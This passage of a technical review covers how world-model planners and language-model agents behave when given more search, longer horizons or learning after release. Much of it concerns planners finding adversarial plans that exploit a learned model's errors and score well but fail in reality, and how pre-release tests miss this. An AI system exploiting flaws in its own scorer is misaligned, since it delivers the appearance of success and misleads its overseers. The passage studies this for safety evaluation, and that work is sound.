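Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) notes the same discrepancy. The model learned both rates, and it predicts only half the actual change in position for a given action. The adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

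When Tian and colleagues retrained the model briefly on corrected positions, success rose from 39 to 82 percent and the adversarial rate fell to 5 percent. The same extra training on the original labels made almost no difference.

A data bug in Wall may explain the study's worst result, and four of the seven highest rates in the table are from Wall. Developers had released the model with this bug, and its average error on held-out data looked normal. The planner's search exposed what that standard check had missed. Tian and colleagues report no such bug for Cube or Reacher, where the planners also lost many solved problems.

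Another result shows that greatly reducing a model's average error does not necessarily eliminate adversarial plans. Recomputing some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model cut its average error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate went from 7 to 10 percent, a rise small enough to be chance.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy compares a plan with the model's prediction for it. Their models predict one state for every block of five actions, so each block should match the change between the predicted states before and after it. The researchers trained a small network on the world model's training data to estimate the sum of the five actions between two consecutive states. It estimates only the sum because the two states don't determine the individual actions. For example, five moves of one unit can end in the same place as one move of five units and four pauses.

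Call the true sum of the planned actions in block t s_t, the network's estimate from the predicted states ŝ_t, and the number of blocks H. The mismatch of a plan is

r = (1/H) · Σ ‖ŝ_t − s_t‖²

and the planner now ranks plans by

ĉ + β · (σ_c / σ_r) · r

Here ĉ is the predicted cost. The standard deviations of predicted cost and mismatch among the plans in that round, σ_c and σ_r, put the two on the same scale. The developers choose the weight β. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check because it goes from planned actions to predicted states and back to actions.

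Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 4, while a sound plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 1. If mismatch has a total weight of 0.1, the adversarial plan scores 0.5 and the sound one 0.4, so the planner picks the sound plan. With a mismatch of 2, the adversarial plan would score 0.3 and still win. The check can therefore work without reliably recognising adversarial plans, as long as it penalises them, relative to the best sound plan, by more than the model's mistaken preference for them.

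After 30 rounds, the check raised success from 39 to 76 percent on Wall, from 64 to 79 percent on Cube and from 77 to 81 percent on TwoRoom. The adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52 to 10 percent. For JEPA-WM with MPPI on Wall, success rose from 56 to 94 percent. The network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and added 0.2 percent to planning time. For Cube, it took 15 minutes and added 3.1 percent. A more familiar remedy, penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagree, reached 61 percent success on Wall.

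The check raised success rates for all seven planners with adversarial rates of 14 percent or more. Five of these gains were statistically significant, though on Reacher success rose only from 37 to 41 percent. The check did not significantly help the other six planners, which had lower adversarial rates, and some did worse with it. For example, JEPA-WM's success rate on Push-T fell from 67 to 52 percent. Developers therefore need to measure a planner's adversarial rate before deciding whether to use the check.

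The check also doesn't make longer searches safe. On Wall, success with the check fell from 76 percent after 30 rounds to 65 percent after 60. The longer search may be finding plans for which both the predicted cost and the mismatch are too low.

### Where a larger search helps

Zhang and Li compared a small search, with 5 rounds of 64 plans, with the released setting of 30 rounds of 300. They ran each on 144 episodes per task, both with a single plan and with a new plan after every five steps of the simulator. These are the success rates with JEPA-WM:

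| Task | One plan, small search | One plan, large search | Replanning, small searches | Replanning, large searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 12.5% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 68.1% |
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 87.5% |

To see why, they carried out every plan in the last round of each single-plan search. On Push-T, the last round of the small search contained a successful plan in only 26 percent of episodes. When it did, the model ranked a successful plan first 68 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a random pick. The model's scores were good enough, but the small search had found few good plans. After the large search, the last round contained a successful plan in 69 percent of episodes.

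By then, though, the scores did little to help the search choose among plans. On PointMaze, the top-ranked plan of the large search succeeded in 75.7 percent of episodes, and a random plan from the same round succeeded in 76.9 percent. Tian and colleagues similarly found that at round 20, most of the remaining differences in predicted cost were error. A search can improve the whole group of plans for many rounds and still be unable to choose well within the final group.

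A perfect model doesn't remove the need for search. *IMWM* (2026) describes an experiment in which the planner used the true dynamics instead of the learned model, with the same limited budget. Success barely improved, and on one task it fell. The remaining failures came from the search.

### Failures that a better search avoids

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, tried to separate search error from model error. They count a failure as search error if another planner would avoid it with the same model, predicted cost and budget, and as model error otherwise. Nobody can try every possible planner, but any planner that does better gives a lower bound on search error.

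Yin and colleagues' better planner corrects a mismatch between the search and the training data. The usual search draws each of the five actions in a block independently. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. In the Push-T training data the figure is 0.89, because real movements tend to continue in one direction. Independent steps tend to cancel out, so the usual search rarely tries the long, steady movements that solve these tasks. The better planner draws one action per block and repeats it five times.

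The experiment covered three world models and three tasks, for a total of 1,188 episodes with each planner. Failures fell from 135 to 61, so search error accounts for at least 55 percent of the original failures, or at least 38 percent after allowing for sampling error. The share was 74 percent on Wall and PointMaze together, and 34 percent on Push-T.

The 55 percent of failures counted as search errors may include some that also involve errors in the model. Under this definition, a planner that returns a plan the model overrates has also made a search error if another planner would have avoided that plan. On Wall, for example, ranking plans by the round-trip check can avoid many adversarial plans, although the check uses a second learned network and so falls outside the comparison that Yin and colleagues allow. In the part of their data they examined most closely, the usual planner stayed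 within the range of the training actions, which suggests that it mostly failed there by missing good plans.

Yin and colleagues also tested repeated actions with a planner that carries out the single best-scoring plan instead of an average of the best ones. Repeating actions raised its successes on Wall from 35 to 54 out of 96 and on PointMaze from 75 to 90, but lowered them on Push-T from 52 to 34. In the 24 Push-T tasks they examined, 35 percent of the planned five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 percent when the cross-entropy method used repeated actions. The plans' median cost when carried out was 0.535, four times the predicted 0.132. Averaging had protected the cross-entropy method from these isolated, badly overrated plans.

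### Why the results differ

More search helps only as long as the model ranks the additional plans correctly, so its effect depends mostly on the task and the model. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tests this by changing only the number of plans the model chooses from. On Push-T, the model picked a successful plan nearly every time one was available, whether it chose from 5 plans or 900. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, more plans helped on the tasks where the model's ranking was most accurate and hurt where it was least accurate. On one Metaworld task, Zhang and Li found that in 38 of 144 episodes, a set of 64 recorded action sequences included one that succeeded, but the model never ranked a successful one first.

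The best budget therefore varies widely. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest search that does about as well as the full 9,000 plans, in 16 combinations of model and task with replanning. It ranged from 3.3 to 80 percent of the full budget. On Reacher, LeWM needed 80 percent. INTACT, a model whose search starts from a learned policy's suggestion, solved all 100 Reacher episodes with a single round of search but only 85 with the full search. The policy's suggestion was already good, and further optimisation made it worse.

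In some settings, extra search makes hardly any difference. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) reports that in RoboCasa, a larger robot simulation, all the candidate plans had the same outcome in 82 percent of situations. Even always choosing the best plan would have gained only 1.4 percentage points.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the groups measuring different things. On Push-T, Zhang and Li also tried a single search of 1,920 plans, which succeeded in 48.6 percent of episodes, between the results for 320 and 9,000 plans. On Wall and PointMaze they tested only the smallest and largest budgets, so they could not have seen a peak in between. Tian and colleagues' figures for JEPA-WM on Wall suggest that there may be one. Their final success rate with the cross-entropy method was 71 percent, close to Zhang and Li's 73.6, but at least one round had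 solved 83 percent of the problems. A planner's success rate can rise a lot as the budget grows beyond 320 plans, then fall somewhat before the budget reaches 9,000.

Replanning recovers many of the losses. The released settings for DINO-WM on Wall stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline, and let the planner replan from wherever it ends up. Under those settings, Tian and colleagues measured 88 percent success after the second plan, and the round-trip check added only one point. Yin and colleagues counted 179 failures in 600 episodes on Wall and PointMaze after the first plan, and 33 after the third. But replanning didn't always make up for a poor search. On Cube, LeWM reached 70 percent success with replanning alone and 81 percent with the check added.

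### What a test at one budget can miss

Suppose developers test DINO-WM on Wall and stop each search at round 11 to save time. They measure a success rate of 56 percent, the highest this planner reaches. If the released planner runs for 30 rounds on the same problems, it solves 58 instead of about 83. It therefore fails on at least 25 problems, or 30 percent, of those it solved in testing. The trend would not have warned the developers, because the success rate and the predicted cost were both improving up to round 11. A test at 30 rounds would also miss the further drop by round 60.

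Developers can learn more by testing at the largest budget they expect to allow, carrying out the plan after every round, and turning replanning off for some of the runs. They can also fix the released planner's budget at a level they have tested, as Li and colleagues do. Tests that use more computing also need extra care with the simulator. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* reports a silent rendering fault that became much more common when the planner did more computing but did not affect ordinary runs without a search.

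When a planner can try again, whether a failed plan matters depends on its consequences. A robot that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can turn around, but a new plan may come too late for a reactor whose pressure is already over the limit.

All of these are small simulated tasks, and success means only that the agent or object ends close enough to its goal. Zhang and Li, for example, check the position at the last step of the episode. A plan could therefore succeed even if it knocked something over on the way, and would fail if it stopped harmlessly short of the goal. The adversarial rates measure how often a search replaces a working plan with one that the model overrates, not how often anyone would be hurt. Boney and colleagues' reactor comes closest to a safety test because it had an explicit pressure limit, which the optimised plan exceeded.

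## What do longer plans and longer runs add?

The searches described so far used different amounts of computing on plans of a fixed length. A released planner may also look further ahead than it did in testing, or work on a task for hours instead of minutes. Longer plans multiply the number of plans to check and let the world model's errors add up over more steps. Longer runs take a system into situations that a short test is too brief to reach.

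### The number of possible plans

With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10ᴴ plans of H steps. The table compares this number with two search budgets.

| Steps | Possible plans | Share covered by 10,000 evaluations | Share covered by 100 million evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | all | all |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 in 100 | all |
| 8 | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | all |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
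| 25 | 10²⁵ | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Ten thousand times as much computing only doubles the depth that a planner can search completely, from four steps to eight.

If 10,000 random plans include no adversarial one, the rule of three limits the share of adversarial plans to about 3 in 10,000 at any horizon. But the number of adversarial plans this limit allows grows with the horizon, from up to three at four steps to 30,000 at eight and 3 × 10²¹ at 25, and a search that follows the score needs to find only one of them.

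Testing short plans also provides no evidence about places that only long plans reach. Suppose the robot moves at most 20 centimetres per step and the faulty corner is three metres away. A plan needs at least 15 steps to get there, so a test of ten-step plans from the same starting point can't find the error, however many plans it includes.

Counting plans overstates the difficulty of testing when many plans pass through the same places. If the model's prediction depends only on the robot's position and its next move, developers can check each combination once. A floor of 100 by 100 squares with ten moves has only 100,000 combinations. The number grows very quickly as the model tracks more variables. Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter has 21 state variables, and ten values for each would give 10²¹ states.

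### How errors add up over a plan

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a model's predicted score can be from the true one. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the tightest possible version. Suppose a robot follows the same plan in the model and in reality, earning between 0 and 1 point at each of H steps. The model assigns the correct number of points to every state, and its only error is in predicting the next state. From any state, it puts at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states.

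1. Both start in the same state, so they agree completely at step 0.
2. At each step, at most a fraction δ of the probability on which they still agree splits off. After t steps, they still agree on at least (1−δ)ᵗ of it.
3. At worst, the part that has split off earns a full point per step in the model and nothing in reality. The expected points at step t then differ by 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ.
4. Adding this up from step 0 to step H−1 gives the bound.

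error ≤ H − (1 − (1−δ)ᴴ) / δ

When δ·H is small, this is close to δ·H(H−1)/2, which is the usual form of the lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the usual conclusion from it, that the loss grows with the square of the horizon. With δ at 1 percent, the two forms give these limits:

| Steps | Usual bound, in points | Tight bound, in points | Tight bound as a share of the maximum score |
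|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 90% |

Going from 10 steps to 100 raises the possible error more than 80-fold. At 1,000 steps, the usual bound is higher than the maximum score, so it no longer rules anything out.

A simple case reaches the tight bound. A robot earns a point for each step it is upright. The model predicts that it will never fall, but in reality it has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step and can't get up. Over 100 steps, the model predicts 100 points, and the robot averages 63.4. Lobel and Parr also show that a planner that picks the policy that scores best in its model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the one that is actually best.

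The planner in the two-room example scores only the robot's final position, so the chance that matters is that the model and reality have diverged by the last step. That chance is at most 1 − (1−δ)ᴴ, or about 10 percent after 10 steps and 63 percent after 100. The discounted safety guarantee from Dalrymple and colleagues uses the same arithmetic, and both bounds fail in the same way if developers measure δ on random situations.

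Under the lemma, a robot one millimetre from its predicted position is in the wrong state. For a model that predicts exact positions, it is more useful to ask whether small errors grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds one centimetre. If L is 1, the error reaches 10 centimetres after 10 steps and a metre after 100. If L is 1.1, as it might be for something balanced on its end, the error is 16 centimetres after 10 steps and over a kilometre after 100. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. A short test may not distinguish these cases, because after five steps the errors are only about 5, 6 and 4 centimetres.

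### What replanning repairs

*AdaReP* (2026) compares planners that replan after every action, after a fixed number of actions, or whenever the observed state is too far from the predicted one.

Each observation resets the model to the true state, so its errors start from zero again. With δ at 1 percent, one 100-step prediction can be off by 36.6 points. Ten 10-step predictions that each start from the true state can be off by only 0.44 points each, or 4.4 in total.

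But the falling robot still averages 63 points. With replanning, the planner can detect that the robot has fallen, but no plan will get it up again. Replanning limits the damage only if the error becomes visible in time and some action can make up for it.

Errors late in a plan can also mislead a planner that replans at every step, because they affect which first action looks best. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of such a planner while keeping its learned model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, only one task still had a higher score than at the standard setting of 6 steps, and scores on the other three fell by 9 to 86 percent.

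A longer horizon helped in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), where the planner compared predicted states with a distant target. It succeeded in 23 percent of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and received no observations after the first. Success rose to 30 percent when it observed and replanned after every step, and to 36 percent when it instead predicted 30 steps ahead without new observations. This is compatible with the result in *HaM-World*, which measured rewards that build up during a task. There, the planner can tell from a short plan which actions earn reward. If it has only the distance to a far-off target to guide it, a plan that is too short may not be enough to work out which way to go.

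Replanning also makes test results harder to interpret. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that the planner optimises a plan of H steps but carries out only the first K. It therefore scores the plan at step H, which the system never reaches under that plan. On Push-T and TwoRoom, scoring plans at step K instead fixed the planner's failures with the same learned model.

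Finally, a longer run contains more decisions. A planner with no failures on 148 test problems could still fail in about 2 percent of decisions. If failures are independent and nothing can undo them, a task with ten decisions could fail up to 18 percent of the time, and one with 100 decisions up to 87 percent.

### Shorter horizons for less accurate models

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead, even when it has enough computing power to look further. They set the horizon with a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and two for γ = 0.5.

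Their explanation is that a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from. At γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so the model's predictions about later states make no difference. Barring ties, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, the number of policies that could be optimal under some model never falls, and it eventually reaches a large share of all policies. With ten states and two actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies under a mild condition on the rewards. With more candidates, a model error is more likely to make the wrong one look best.

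Suppose engineers fit the model to n observations of each combination of state and action. Write γ₀ for the discount factor that the task really calls for, R for the highest possible reward, and M for the number of combinations multiplied by the number of candidate policies at γ. With probability at least 1−p, the loss from planning with γ is at most

R · (γ₀ − γ) / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ)) + 2R / (1−γ)² · √(ln(2M/p) / 2n)

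The first part is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as γ approaches γ₀. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ but shrinks with more data. An intermediate horizon is usually best, and the best horizon gets longer as the model improves.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. They fitted models to between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions. The task's γ₀ was 0.99, but the best γ averaged below about 0.65, a horizon of roughly three steps. The best γ rose with the amount of data.

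They found the same pattern in a planner with an accurate simulator but too little computing power to explore it fully. The planner estimated the value of each action from a sample of simulated futures. An intermediate planning depth always performed best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) replicated the result with inaccurate models. They call the problem "planner overfitting", by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data. They found another remedy: planning as though the system will sometimes act at random. This gives a much lower predicted score to a plan that depends on one exact sequence of mispredicted moves.

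These results give developers a reason to lengthen the horizon after release, because the best horizon grows when they improve the model or pay for more computing. Tests at the old horizon then don't cover the longer plans that the system will consider.

### Search can hurt even with an accurate model

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) use a simple example and experiments to argue that model error is not the whole problem, and that search can be unsafe even with a highly accurate model.

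In the example, the model is perfect. One of ten actions moves the system along a chain towards a reward, and the other nine lead to a dead end. A random plan of n steps avoids the dead end with probability 10⁻ⁿ, so a search of 1,000 plans finds a good one with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰

This probability is 63 percent at three steps and about one in ten million at ten. The cross-entropy method would do no better, because every failed plan scores zero and the search can't tell which ones are closer to succeeding. The same formula gives the chance that random testing finds an error reachable by only one exact sequence of moves.

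The experiments used two learning systems with similar models. TD-MPC2 chooses its actions by search, while MR.Q normally follows a learned policy. Chang and colleagues added the same search to MR.Q, looking three steps ahead. This lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks, while search improved TD-MPC2's score on 12 of them. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, MR.Q's model had about a third less error than TD-MPC2's, but search still lowered MR.Q's score by 174 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 40.

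Chang and colleagues trace the damage to the value function, a learned estimate of all the reward that will follow the last step of a plan. Both systems add this estimate to the rewards predicted for the first three steps. MR.Q trains the value function on the actions its policy would take, but the search tries other actions and finds endings whose value the function overestimates. To correct this, they trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate. On one group of tasks, where scores are relative to an older method, MR.Q scored 1.46 without search, 0.67 with search and 1.54 with search and the correction. On another group, the corrected search still scored slightly lower than no search, at 0.81 against 0.84.

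This challenges the view that errors building up in the model are the main obstacle. However, the experiments looked only three steps ahead, where such errors have little time to build up, so they don't show that long predictions are harmless. They show that a planner with a short horizon can still depend on a long-range estimate. Developers who compared only the model's predicted states with real ones would find the model accurate and miss the errors that the search exploits.

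### Agents without a separate world model

An agent built on a language model, by contrast, usually writes out its reasoning, runs a command or uses some other tool, reads the result and continues. Any knowledge it has of the world is in the same weights that determine its actions. Developers have no predicted cost to compare with the true cost, no δ to put into the simulation lemma and no complete list of the plans that the agent rejected.

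When such an agent fails, we can therefore rarely tell whether it exploited a model error in the sense that a planner does. Researchers can still measure how much further its search reaches when it has longer to work. Some of that search takes place in the real environment, where a bad attempt can do harm before the agent abandons it.

### The AI Security Institute's study of token budgets

A language-model agent's search budget is usually a number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested what larger budgets add. Most of them work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

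In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its text grew too long, it replaced the earlier part with a summary. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The researchers also reused results from two sets of hacking tasks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

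The table shows the average gain when the budget increases from the one evaluators typically use to the largest one tested. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last two columns compare a single long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget.

| Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
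|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

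The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the typical budgets are already large. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports a rise of about 25 percent on the same benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

A set of attempts counts as a success if any one of them succeeds, so several attempts help most on short questions, where each can be a fresh guess. On the mathematics and software tasks, ten attempts did better than one only near the largest budgets, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt. Testers therefore can't assume that ten runs of a million tokens will achieve what one run of ten million would.

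McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off if its final stretch rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. On a set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

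A curve can also level off because of how the test works. Without feedback, at least 92 percent of attempts on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and few ran out of tokens. A different set-up might have kept the search going.

These are measures of success, and a higher score on a mathematics problem is not evidence of unsafe behaviour. McFadyen and colleagues also count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions is correct. This is a generous measure of everyday usefulness but a reasonable measure of what the model's search can reach, because a single harmful action matters even if the agent's other actions are harmless.

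### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the tokens that agents needed for a task with the time it would take a skilled person. In 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, longer tasks required more tokens, even when AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task.

Suppose an agent uses one million tokens for every hour a task would take a human. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it can finish one- and two-hour tasks, but it has to stop a quarter of the way through a ten-hour task. It will fail every ten-hour task, including any it could have completed with more tokens. The test also doesn't show what the agent does in the later hours, when it may have gained access to more systems or have more of its own earlier mistakes to deal with.

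The Last Ones, one of the hacking tests, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models in the study, the estimate on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The budget grew 20-fold but the estimate only sevenfold, so either long tasks also fail for reasons other than budget, or the tokens they need grow faster than their length. AISI's figures don't settle which explanation is right. Its fitted curves imply that doubling a task's length at most doubles the tokens needed, but its rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute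 task and millions for an hour, imply a steeper rise.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more tokens because the task is larger from using more tokens on the same task. A pre-release run can have too small a task or too few tokens. Testing an agent on one-hour tasks, even with plenty of tokens, doesn't show what it does on a ten-hour task.

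### Gains beyond the budgets used in training

Language models learn to reason at length during training, where each task uses a limited amount of computing. Developers might hope that, after release, extra tokens stop helping beyond the largest amount used in training, because a test at that amount would then reveal nearly everything the model can do.

Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that this limit no longer holds for some models. The essay, published in November by the research group Forethought, uses the term compute extrapolation for gains that continue when a model uses more computing per task than it did in training. Tillman sets the threshold at an amount of computing per task, N, chosen so that 99 percent of the training computing went to tasks that each used less than N. This keeps a few unusually compute-heavy training tasks from distorting the comparison.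 A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps improving above N.

Two numbers describe how much a model gains from computing beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope is the gain above N divided by the gain that the trend below N predicts. Suppose a model scores 60 points at N and had been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in computing. The trend predicts 80 points at 100 times N. If the model scores 70 there, it has gained 10 points instead of the predicted 20, so the slope is 0.5.

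Tillman says there is "pretty good evidence" that early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not extrapolate in this way. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found a similar limit in an older planner, MuZero, which searches a tree of possible moves in a learned model. In most of their tasks, MuZero had trained with 10 to 50 simulated sequences per move. When they allowed it 625, its median score was 4.7 percentage points below the baseline, possibly because model errors built up along the longer sequences. In unfamiliar mazes, performance dropped sharply beyond 125 sequences. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, performance did not begin to fall until 3,125.

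Tillman is less certain about recent models, writing that the evidence "suggests" laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects it to be easier in mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward, and believes that in many cases the ceiling will be extremely high or absent. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how much computing each training task used. The AISI results fit the idea, since many curves were still rising at the largest budgets, but without the training figures outsiders can't tell how many of those gains lay beyond N.

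Developers have those figures for their own models and can measure the ceiling directly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that a score at one fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory if performance has not levelled off. If Tillman is right that the ceilings are high, developers may not be able to afford to test up to the point where performance levels off.

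## Is it still the tested planner once it learns after release?

A planner can search longer or further ahead with the same code and weights that developers tested, but learning after release may change them. Learning can update the world model, which changes how plans score. It can also update the planner, or the policy that suggests plans to it, which changes which plans the search reaches. Even if every weight stays fixed, the planner can store notes, skills and tools that alter later searches.

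### What the earlier test still covers

Updating the world model doesn't change what happens when the system carries out a tested plan. A plan that hit a wall in the simulator will still hit it, but the updated model may rank that plan first. Passing the earlier tests therefore no longer shows what the planner will choose. An earlier safety proof applies only to the old model, so the verifier has to redo it for the new one.

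If only the planner changes, the model's errors stay the same, and measurements of them remain valid. A verifier that checks every plan before use still enforces the same specification in the same model. Developers lose only their evidence about which plans the search is likely to reach.

A change in stored memory is the easiest to overlook because it leaves the weights the same. A test that starts with an empty memory covers only runs that start that way.

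### A correction that makes a bad plan win

Suppose the developers of the two-room robot have repaired the faulty corner, and a new test finds no adversarial plan. The model predicts how far the robot moves in one step from how dark the surface ahead looks:

predicted movement = 20 · (1 − b·d) centimetres

Here d is the darkness, from 0 for the pale floor to 1 for the black wall, and b is a learned weight. The training data contain only pale floors and black walls, so the model learns b = 1 and correctly predicts 20 centimetres per step on the floor and no movement into the wall. In testing, the planner evaluates driving straight at the goal, four metres away. The model correctly predicts that the robot will stop at the wall, two metres short of the goal, so the planner rejects that plan and chooses the route through the door, which leads to within 20 centimetres of the goal.

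After release, the robot works on a grey carpet with d = 0.5. The model predicts 10 centimetres per step, but the robot moves 20. Each update lowers b, until it reaches 0.01 and the error on the carpet is only a millimetre. The model uses the same weight for the wall, so it now predicts that the robot will move 19.8 centimetres per step there. The straight plan's predicted distance from the goal drops from two metres to almost zero, so the planner picks it and the robot drives into the wall. Developers who monitored the prediction error would have seen it only improve, because the robot had not touched a wall between its release and the crash.

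The collision adds data, but no value of b fits both surfaces. Counting one step on the carpet and one into the wall equally gives b = 0.8, which predicts 12 centimetres on the carpet and 4 into the wall. If the updates use only the last five steps, the collision soon drops out of the data and b falls again. Keeping some of the original data in every update, as Ross and Bagnell do, would have left a large error, from which the engineers could have seen that they needed a better model. A world model used in practice has millions of weights and can separate carpets from walls more easily, but its predictions for different places still share weights.

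### World models that learn while the planner runs

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates a world model between plans. The system carries out the first part of a plan, compares the result with the prediction, adjusts the model's last layers by one gradient step and plans again. Each update uses the five most recent observed transitions.

Learning after release can make up for missing training data. With 1,000 training trajectories of a single block shape, a frozen model succeeded in 28.1 percent of pushing tasks with that shape, and an adapting one in 60.8 percent. A frozen model with 16 times as much data reached only 43.5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that world models should keep learning after release, and that adaptation is "safe to apply" in familiar conditions, by which they mean it doesn't reduce success.

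Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, point out a weakness. The planner's own choices produce the data, so the model can fit them well and still be wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. Their alternative minimises

L = L_pred + α · L_plan

L_pred is the prediction error on observed transitions, L_plan is the average predicted cost of the planner's candidate plans, and α sets the balance between them. The method deliberately makes the model optimistic by reducing L_plan, so the candidates appear to end closer to the goal.

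The table shows success rates after up to 30 rounds of replanning, when only the model's next-state predictor adapts. The corruptions include blur, noise and darkening of the camera image.

| Task | World model | Conditions | Frozen | Prediction error only | With optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Temporal straightening | Corrupted images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Reacher | LeWM | Corrupted images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
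| Push-T | DINO-WM | Corrupted images | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Pushing other shapes | Temporal straightening | Unfamiliar shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Corrupted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | As in training | 93.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% |

Both methods lowered success on TwoRoom, so adaptation is not harmless everywhere. Mete and colleagues don't know why it fails there.

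The stated benefit of optimism is that an optimistic plan either reaches the goal or fails and produces data that correct the model. That works in a simulator, where a failure wastes only a few steps. But an optimistic model underestimates the cost of a plan, which is an error that pre-release runs are meant to find. A higher success rate also doesn't show that the extra failed attempts would be harmless on a real machine.

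Both groups restore the original weights after each task, which makes their systems much easier to test. Developers can leave adaptation on during the test, and the results apply to the model and its learning rule as long as later tasks resemble the tested ones. Without the reset, later tasks would start from weights nobody had tested. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) names miscalibration as a main risk of adapting during use and recommends comparing predicted with actual progress.

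### A planner added after release

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave a robot's policy unchanged and add a planner. A learned value function estimates how close the policy is to completing its task. When the estimate shows a loss of progress, the planner searches a learned world model for a short correction, carries it out and returns control to the policy. The same value function also scores the planner's plans.

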